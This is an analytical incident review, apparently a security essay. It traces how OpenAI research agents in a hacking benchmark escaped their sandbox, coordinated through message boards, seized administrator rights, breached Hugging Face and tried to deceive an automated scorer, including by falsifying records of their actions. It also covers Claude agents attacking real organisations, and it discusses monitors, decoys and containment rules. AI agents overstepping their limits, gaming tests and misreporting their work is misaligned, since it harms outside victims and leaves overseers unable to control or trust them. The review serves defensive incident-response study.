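| 20 April | An agent leaves a stray file in the package service | No clear match | OpenAI, in the service's records | Nothing reported |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | Nearest to command and control | OpenAI, in the same records | Nothing reported |
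| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around then, an internal team sees disallowed access and the message board | Exploitation | OpenAI | Nothing reported |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service and create accounts | Exploitation, installation | OpenAI | Nothing that day |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents scanning the internal network | Reconnaissance, from inside | OpenAI's on-call staff | Staff trace the alert to the test and let the run continue |
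| 5 and 6 July | After an outage, staff find the compromise | Installation | OpenAI | Staff take the service offline, revoke logins and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | None | OpenAI | New restrictions apply |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | Exploitation, command and control | OpenAI | Nothing reported |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's production systems | Delivery to actions on objectives | Hugging Face; OpenAI, from its agents' side | Hugging Face cuts off access on 13 July |
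| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual account activity in the package service | Actions on objectives, inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Staff begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

### One incident, two chains

From Hugging Face's side, the attack followed the 2011 model closely. The agents found logins that Hugging Face's users had exposed on the internet, then prepared a malicious dataset and uploaded it. Hugging Face's software processed the dataset, which let the agents run commands. They installed a program that fetched new instructions every few seconds, then collected passwords, moved to other machines and downloaded data. The security vendor Elastic has matched each stage to detection rules already in its products. The match is plausible because the techniques were familiar, but it was made after the attack and does not show whether anyone would have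 acted on the alerts.

The model fits the events inside OpenAI much less well. As with any deployed agent, there was no delivery stage. The message board was the nearest thing to command and control, though nobody was directing the agents. It appeared two weeks before any agent is known to have reached the internet through the package service. Anyone who expected the stages in order would probably have treated the first message as a curiosity, since none of the usual earlier stages had happened.

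### Which signals could have stopped it?

The first stray file appeared 82 days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, and the first internet access through the package service came 46 days before. These lead times make the warnings seem more useful than they were.

The file written on 20 April was barely a warning, since agents write files constantly. It matters only because OpenAI later worked backwards to find the earliest one. The message of 12 May was more unusual. An agent could not reach a protein database that its task required, reasoned that another agent might have a copy, and left a note asking for it. The note might have seemed quite sensible to someone who read it alone.

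By 26 May the agents had broken out of a sealed test and reached the open internet, and a team inside OpenAI noticed. This was a much stronger signal, because an agent in a sealed test has no legitimate reason to be online. It still needed checking, since OpenAI allowed some other experiments limited internet access. On the same day, agents in one of those experiments used exposed logins to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. Hugging Face could in principle have seen the relay, but it would have been one of many new programs that people upload there all day. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that episode to the July intrusion.

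The best chance came on 27 June, when the on-call staff worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package service as a message board and a way into the rest of the network. They nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop. Eight days later, when the outage led to a full investigation, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

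Some allowance for hindsight is fair. OpenAI does not report how many similar alerts its staff had handled, or how many were harmless. A test of hacking ability will set off security alarms even when it goes well, so staff could not finish any such test if they stopped it whenever an alarm went off. That might excuse ignoring a network scan, but less so once somebody has found out what the scan was for.

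Other reporting also suggests the problem was visible at the time. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about two employees who had told executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The newspaper had seen messages, but its sources were anonymous.

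After the tests resumed in July, the traces became obvious enough that anyone who opened the folder would have known something was wrong. Within three hours of the first post on the main message board, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages. That part of the package service held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and 1.2 million of them were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent each other. After an initial look at the rest, METR thought that less than 5% came from legitimate use. This reversed the usual problem for defenders, who have to find a rare attack among a large amount of normal activity.

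The agents' return to the internet is the closest thing to a good detection point in this case. They needed it to reach Hugging Face, it left records in a service OpenAI controlled, and it happened just over three days before they first extracted data from a production machine. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. I see no reason to doubt that the agents' reasoning contained enough evidence, since they wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded that system because of this incident, so one would expect it to catch this incident.

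### A closed route and a new one

OpenAI broke the chain on 5 and 6 July by removing the shared login from new experiments, blocking the route that agents had used to gain administrator rights, and moving to a fresh copy of the package service, which erased the old messages. The new copy came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and the agents' first few attempts to reach the internet through it failed. An agent got through at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild. The hacking tests had resumed only on 7 July, so the agents had needed about a day at most. Lockheed Martin claims that one broken link stops an attack, but these measures stopped the agents for only about two days, and the tests were not running for much of that time.

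One reason is that the package service still had to fetch things from outside, and it had more than one flaw. The other reason, which is specific to AI, is that the agents that built the new message board ran on a model OpenAI had trained partly while the old board and the old internet route existed. OpenAI later found that when proper tools were missing during training, agents sometimes received rewards for exploiting whatever else they could reach, and did so more often as training went on. Erasing the messages did not remove this learned behavior. The kill chain's installation stage covers things like a human intruder's backdoor, which an investigator can find on a disk and delete, but it has no place for something a model has learned.

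Over one of the training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents passing on data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. Counting all incidents together would not have revealed this increase.

### Thirteen hours on a weekend

The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face production machine, a worker that processes datasets, at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). By the end, they had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

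On 19 July, OpenAI began to stop the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including logins for the company's security monitoring tool, and took over a machine that the package service ran on. If Hugging Face had needed as long to respond, someone would have had to receive an alert by about 23:30 on Saturday to keep the agents from spreading that far.

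Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It does not describe what happened to the alerts that weekend, but the change suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt the attack

Hugging Face uses language models to pick out the security alerts that deserve attention. It found the intrusion by connecting several alerts, none of which revealed it alone. The company has not published which alerts these were or exactly when it connected them.

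The agents ran most of the campaign from a machine outside both companies, which they had taken over by exploiting an application that a cloud provider's customer had left open. Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine while shutting the attack down, and used them to work out what the agents had done. According to Hugging Face's account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the staff matched the recovered commands to records from their own systems, used an AI model to decode instructions that the agents had encrypted, and sorted about 17,600 actions into some 6,280 clusters of related activity. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days.

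The staff first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers.

The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show how concentrated the attack was:

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
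|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox, setting up command and control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through clusters and the network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

The figure for 11 July averages one action every 11 seconds. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Failed attempts also leave traces, which should help a defender, but Hugging Face says that agents replace a failed path faster than people do and produce more evidence than people can interpret.

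More than a quarter of the recovered actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The company probably knows about most of these from the log on the outside machine, which it was lucky to have. A victim without such a log would have seen only the part of the attack that touched its own systems, and might never have learned where the attack came from.

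Even with the log, the two companies took four days to discover that they were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, worried that its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face logins among files that agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI realised what had happened when Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. Hugging Face also had evidence of the link, because its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server.

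### Cheating on a test

The agents broke into Hugging Face to pass ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the discussion.

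Many of the 198 tasks may have no solution. The test's creators estimate that in 30 to 40% of all the tasks, nobody can use the specified flaw to attack the program. Models have failed to solve a smaller share than that, so they might have passed some of the others in unintended ways.

The investigators disagree about what the agents hoped to find. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted the solutions, and OpenAI reported much the same. METR, which had read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the main message board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and took it to mean that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool that check.

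METR's account seems more convincing, because agents that could already calculate the flags had little need for a list of answers. It also suggests that the intrusion was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first night.

The same mistaken belief led agents to research ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found small trials of this in about 7% of the transcripts. The agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer rather than people, but human investigators rely on the same records.

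The motive was predictable, which is useful to a defender. An unsolvable task plays a similar role here to the stressors in Shaw and Sellers' critical path, and a developer can list such tasks in advance. If OpenAI had closely watched only the runs on those 198 tasks, it would have covered nearly all the tasks that came up on the message board with about a fifth of the effort. But watching only those runs would not be safe, because some agents in the UK institute's test that same month behaved just as badly when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

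### Many runs and no single intruder

A kill chain describes one attacker working towards one goal. Hugging Face's account likewise refers to "the agent", but METR counted about 700 agents in the attack, each working on its own task in its own run.

The agent that started the main message board was asking for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. The next morning, it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which began assigning work to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point taken on jobs that could be traced back to this newer agent. A different agent found working Hugging Face logins on 10 July and a way to read files on a production machine on 11 July, and another was the first to run commands there. METR also looked at 533 agents that had already been on the board for several hours, and more than 90% of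 them quickly joined the attack. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others.

Nothing in OpenAI's account points to a long-term plan. The notes in May and the administrator rights in June served whatever task an agent had at the time. But the agents left behind messages, accounts and working methods, and later agents used some of these. Preparation therefore accumulated, although no agent seems to have intended it. METR could not check this for April and May, which were outside its scope, and it saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

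This makes dwell time hard to measure. It was a few days at most if the intruder was a single run, but 54 days if the intruder was all the activity between the first internet access on 26 May and the alert on 19 July.

A staged model can cope with this if it tracks the access that any agent could gain instead of one attacker's progress. On 27 June, that would have included administrator rights over a service that large numbers of agents used, and a message board where agents were explaining their methods to each other. Such access is alarming whatever the agents intended. Tracking it also means that analysts don't have to guess the intruder's goal, which few would have got right, because an intruder who controls several clusters but opens only five customer datasets, as this one did, does not look like a thief or a spy.

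For about four days in July, Hugging Face could treat the agents as a single intruder without being far wrong, because they divided up the tasks, shared tools and tried not to duplicate each other's work. That assumption fails for the weeks before, when early warning would have been most valuable.

It is also unclear how much the defenders did to end the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators that METR had identified. METR does not know why, but suspects that something outside the agents shut them down. The remaining agents downloaded source code the following night, but activity on the board had already fallen substantially by the time Hugging Face cut them off.

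### Would it happen with the safeguards on?

OpenAI says customers do not get these models in this form. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and OpenAI never meant to release it. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its public products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. A separate model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked.

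The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do this, but a better one to what can go wrong inside an AI company, where new models run first and often without those protections. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at that scale. Applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, it would have left seven, and a single agent found both the logins and the first way in. But seven agents might never have found each other, and much of what happened depended on there being many agents.

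### What other laboratories found

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April.

Anthropic had told these agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment had left the connection open. They therefore did not have to break out of a sandbox, and a defender watching for that stage would have seen nothing. The agents mostly used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords.

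In one incident, the model published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used logins stolen from that company to get further into its systems. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real and carried on. In the third, a newer research model also concluded that its target was real and stopped by itself.

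Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is reasonable for the runs in which the model believed it was in a simulation, but harder to accept for the four in which it had worked out that it was not. The newest model behaved better, which is encouraging, but three incidents, each with a different model and task, are weak evidence of a trend.

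Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the incidents. Anthropic had also missed some of them for months, but it identified all three within a day of starting to look. The evidence was clear once someone read it, as with OpenAI's message board.

The unusual transfers of 28 July set off AISI's alarm, up to three days after the agents had begun misbehaving. The team running the test started reading the agent's activity within minutes. After finding malicious code it had submitted to a public software project, they stopped all related tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, before reviewing the other runs. OpenAI's on-call staff had understood roughly as much about their own agents on 27 June but decided to let the run continue.

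## Turning an early warning into an intervention

An agent can keep working after an alert until people finish responding to it. Someone has to decide that the alert deserves attention, which security teams call triage, and then identify what kind of event it describes. Someone with the authority to halt the work has to do so, and responders have to remove everything the agent could use to start again.

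### From the alert to a stopped agent

OpenAI's on-call staff handled triage well on 27 June but mistook a break-in for part of a hacking test. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Its security staff could read a network alert, but specialists in model behaviour might have seen sooner why it mattered that agents were leaving each other notes.

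Official definitions had a similar gap. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) summarises comments that companies and others sent to NIST, the US government's standards agency. Anthropic and Microsoft both said that the existing federal definitions of an incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. If an agent has a valid login and permission to run commands, staff can spend a long time arguing about whether what it did counts as an incident.

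Authority to intervene is easier to settle in advance. In a SANS post after the July intrusion, Rob T. Lee described a post-mortem he had helped write for security executives. The post-mortem's recommendations include naming a human owner for every agent and, before any emergency, giving someone the authority to shut it down.

Containment took OpenAI much longer than stopping the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. Removing accounts would not have been enough, because the agents had a stolen signing key that let them issue themselves new administrator logins. They did not need a backdoor, so a search for one could have found nothing while they still had access. OpenAI also rebuilt the compromised cluster and its storage. By 23 July staff had reported shutting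 down every job that used the research model's family, but on 29 July OpenAI shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic.

Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. According to Lee, its staff could not tell scattered pieces of test code from real malicious software, so replacing the machines was safer than trying to work out which ones the agents had altered.

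### How much time a responder has

OpenAI's timeline shows how quickly the agents moved once they had a way forward:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first extract data from a Hugging Face production machine | They share the logins it contained | 26 minutes |
| Agents first run a command on a production machine | They have commands running on several | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| Agents first run a command on a production machine | They have administrator-level access across several clusters | Under 13 hours |
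| OpenAI's alert on 19 July | Agents read the company's stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert on 19 July | Agents take over a machine running the package service | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert on 19 July | Staff begin to stop the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The Target attackers took 18 days to get from their first login to most of the tills, and Target had about two days between the first urgent alert and the first theft of card data. The SolarWinds attackers waited five months before deploying their malware. Comparing these attacks with AI ones exaggerates the difference between people and AI, because the networks were different and the human intruders had reasons to be patient. Kutscher's account of criminals who do their damage as fast as they can suggests that defenders should not count on two days against people either.

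OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something concerning in an agent's reasoning. If the teams it pages cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. This changes more than the response time, because doubt is now a reason to pause, whereas in June it allowed the run to continue.

If staff had taken an hour to respond on 19 July, they would still have paused the agents by about 13:03, well before the agents read the stored secrets. On 11 July, an hour would have been too slow to stop the agents sharing Hugging Face's logins. Only an automatic response could reliably have stopped them in the 26 minutes available. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test if the people it pages do not reply quickly.

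Neither limit covers the time before a monitor detects anything. At the UK's AI Security Institute, that delay was up to three days, although staff stopped all related tests within an hour of the alert.

### Responses agreed in advance

Whether to act on a doubtful alert depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, H the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and C the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

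p > C / (C + H)

Suppose halting a run wastes $10,000 of work if the alert is false and prevents $1 million of harm if it is real. A company should then halt the run if the alert has more than about a 1% chance of being real. If the company instead halts the whole model, which wastes $1 million if the alert is false and prevents no additional harm, the chance has to exceed 50%. Most alerts are false because hostile runs are rare, so a company needs cheap responses that it can use often.

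The table below adapts Lockheed Martin's grid of defensive actions to an AI agent. The responses are illustrative, but most entries under "deny" follow NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents.

| Stage | Deny | Detect | Deceive | Agreed response | Cost if the alarm is false |
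|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring beyond the task | Limit access to what the task needs | Compare files opened with the task | Decoy documents | Log the run in more detail | Storage and an analyst's time |
| Gaining more access | Give each run a short-lived login | Flag new administrator rights | Decoy passwords | Revoke the run's logins | One task fails |
| Contacting other agents or the internet | Allow only listed destinations | Watch a single gateway | Decoy package service | Halt the run | One agent's work, perhaps days of it |
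| Leaving material for later runs | Use each machine once | Search shared storage for notes and accounts | Decoy administrator account | Halt every run of that test and rebuild shared services | A delayed test |
| Obtaining computing power | Cap what a run can start | Flag jobs that nobody requested | Decoy cluster | Freeze new jobs from that model | Delays to other research |
| Copying the weights | Keep agents away from the weights | Flag very large transfers | Decoy weights file | Cut outside connections and halt the model | All work on the model stops |
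| Attacking an outsider | Block unapproved outside traffic | Check logs and victims' reports | (none) | Halt the model and warn the victim | The same, plus a needless scare for the supposed victim |

Halting a model that customers use would cost far more than halting a research prototype, so a company might reserve that response for the last two stages.

The original grid also had a heading for slowing an attacker down, which could be valuable when an agent tries to copy a model. Cutting a connection from one gigabit per second to 100 megabits per second would lengthen the transfer of five terabytes of weights from 11 hours to more than four and a half days. A permanent cap on outgoing traffic would inconvenience researchers who move large datasets, but it would give responders time to act even if the transfer began over a weekend.

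An AI developer can also act under the "destroy" heading, which Lockheed Martin left blank, because it owns the machines its agents run on and can delete an agent, its accounts and its weights. But deleting the weights would destroy evidence. OpenAI moved its research model's weights to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

A company that cannot tell which runs are involved may have to stop all of them. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that failing to grasp the scope of an incident could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". Giving each run its own identity makes detection easier and helps the company stop only the runs involved.

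The case for deciding in advance also applies to organisations that do not build AI. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in December CISA described intrusions across government and critical infrastructure and called for tighter access controls and "advance authorization".

### Decoy logins and machines

A decoy is a login, file or machine with no real use. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to touch it, so it should raise far fewer false alarms than most detectors.

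Lee argues that after the July intrusion, decoys should be a main defence rather than an optional extra. The agents' early probing of Hugging Face produced signals that were each too minor to escalate. Lee says that agents cannot easily tell real logins and systems from fake ones, so fake logins, package services and clusters would slow them down and give defenders a signal they could trust. Lee admits to being an enthusiast for the post-mortem and does not cite a test of whether agents can spot decoys.

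The timeline partly supports the argument. At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent shared 14 working Hugging Face logins that it had found in a public dataset, after confirming that the accounts could change files. If one of those logins had been a decoy, Hugging Face could have received an alert about 19 hours before the agents first extracted data from a production machine. But criminals also look for exposed logins, so the alert might not have stood out. A decoy inside OpenAI's research network would have been more informative, because only the company's staff and software should have been able to reach it. OpenAI is now adding decoy tripwires of this kind.

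An AI model that repeatedly meets decoys in training may learn to recognise them, much as OpenAI's agents learned to exploit whatever tools they could reach. An agent that notices one fake login may also conclude that everything around it is fake. In the UK institute's tests, agents attacked real people after persuading themselves that their targets were simulated, so an obvious decoy could make an agent more reckless with real systems. Developers should test for this before placing decoys near anything important.

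### The American guidance of October 2026

About a year before the Hugging Face intrusion, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argued that emergency plans could reduce the damage from failures of human oversight. The October guidance is voluntary and also covers smaller failures. The guidance's title uses "super intelligence", or SI, the US government's preferred term for AI.

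NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the operator's limits or the means of human oversight. An event can qualify without harming anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. By this definition, OpenAI had an incident on 26 June, when agents took administrator rights over the package service. Staff would have had much less to debate the next day if they had been using this definition.

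The definition excludes actions that an outside attacker causes by feeding an agent hidden instructions. That makes sense for classifying causes, but responders will rarely know at first whether somebody has hijacked an agent. They should probably stop the agent either way and classify the incident later.

The guidance has ten practices in five stages, which follow the defender's work instead of the attacker's:

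| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

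The agencies tell developers to prepare for agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in a system's setup. Developers should restrict communication between agents, look for places where an agent could leave something behind, and pay particular attention to routes for copying weights or running a model unmonitored. They should also tell agents clearly what is out of bounds, which the UK institute had not done in the test that went wrong. They should have a written policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and software that carries out those responses automatically. For the second practice, organisations should agree on severity scores, run drills and set up a channel through which affected outsiders can report an incident.

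**Detect.** Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies caution against relying only on AI to monitor AI. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI monitors during tests because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies' advice is sensible because AI monitors can share blind spots, but people will have to focus on a small sample and the most serious alerts.

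The agencies want developers to have policies on when to take a model or test offline. The practice on preserving evidence comes before the one on shutting agents down, but a team that finished preserving evidence before starting the shutdown would leave the agents running for extra hours. A team can do both at once by copying the logs while halting the runs.

**Recover.** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests the day after it rebuilt the package service, and agents soon got back onto the internet. The seventh practice addresses this mistake. Johnson adds that the guidance calls for executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing the risks. That is reasonable for a restart, which can wait, but requiring an executive's approval for a pause would be dangerous late at night or on a weekend, when executives may be hard to reach.

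The last three practices ask a developer to report to the people affected, the government and the public. They could help a victim learn sooner where an attack came from. Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance mentions victims in its eighth practice and in its advice to set up a reporting channel, but the agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test agents. A developer can warn a victim only after discovering that there is one. Neither of the victims Anthropic reached after its own review had noticed anything. A company under attack may not know that the intruder is an AI agent, let alone whose reporting channel to use.

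The NSA (2026) encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices, although the document itself is addressed to a narrower audience. The roles of developers, deployers and users are still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists clarifying them as future work. NIST also plans to update its general incident response guidelines.

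### OpenAI's escalation rules

OpenAI is preparing a protocol that will define which behaviour staff must escalate and what they should do at each level of severity. Its examples of such behaviour are attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and breaches of another company's security. The agents' activity on 27 June would have met at least two of these triggers, whatever staff thought its purpose was.

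The company also plans to specify who can pause or end the work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. In principle, a case like June's should then reach people with the authority to stop the work. But the plan will help only if the people on call believe they can stop an important test without damaging their careers, and a new protocol does not remove the pressure to finish tests quickly.

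OpenAI plans to set thresholds for three responses to problems that appear during training: containing the model immediately, correcting the problem while training continues, and correcting it before the next training run. These matter because halting a run does not undo what a model has already learned. OpenAI's report does not give the thresholds, so outsiders cannot judge whether they are strict. The thresholds would need to account for severity, since the overall rate of unauthorised communication gave no warning during the July model's training.

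Meta's published 2026 policy starts from a list of model abilities that could make loss of control possible. A developer can test for these abilities before anything goes wrong, whereas OpenAI's triggers require an agent to misbehave first. But knowing a model's abilities is not enough for the person on call to decide whether to stop a particular run. A developer needs both kinds of rule, and should use the results of ability tests to set how little misbehaviour triggers a halt.

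### Signals that only outsiders can see

Once an agent leaves its developer's network, other companies may see it first. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents began running commands in an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open. That was about 44 hours before they first extracted data from a Hugging Face production machine. Modal could have shut the application down, and the agents would have lost the base for most of their campaign. But it had little reason to, because the agents had not broken into Modal's own platform and customers pay Modal to run their code.

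A cloud company can suspend a machine and an AI provider can close an account, but only the developer can halt a secret model everywhere. An outsider with a suspicion therefore needs to know whom to call, and the developer needs someone ready to answer. An outsider who acts alone also risks taking an innocent customer's business offline.

Bollinger and colleagues note that the companies best able to see an agent's requests for computing power are not now looking for AI safety risks. They propose a dedicated international monitor, independent of AI developers and of any single country, and run as a network of organisations instead of one central agency. It would collect transcripts that users post, look for unexpected connections or copies of AI systems, and compare what systems tell their operators with what the systems do. National AI safety institutes would help it obtain evidence that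 companies do not publish.

The case for an independent monitor is strong because a developer may be slow to report its own failures and a national agency may be reluctant to share what it knows. Bollinger and colleagues think philanthropists could fund the monitor now, and they consider steady funding from outside the industry the most useful single step. They also want formal agreements for cloud and AI providers to share data, and teams that combine AI expertise with investigative skills.

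They concede that public evidence alone is not enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The most informative records, such as a provider's internal logs, are private, and outsiders can see less as agents move from cloud services to local computers. The proposed monitor would also have no power to stop anything. In July, it could perhaps have told OpenAI and Hugging Face that they were dealing with the same agents, but it would have needed data from Modal or one of the two companies to find out before they did.
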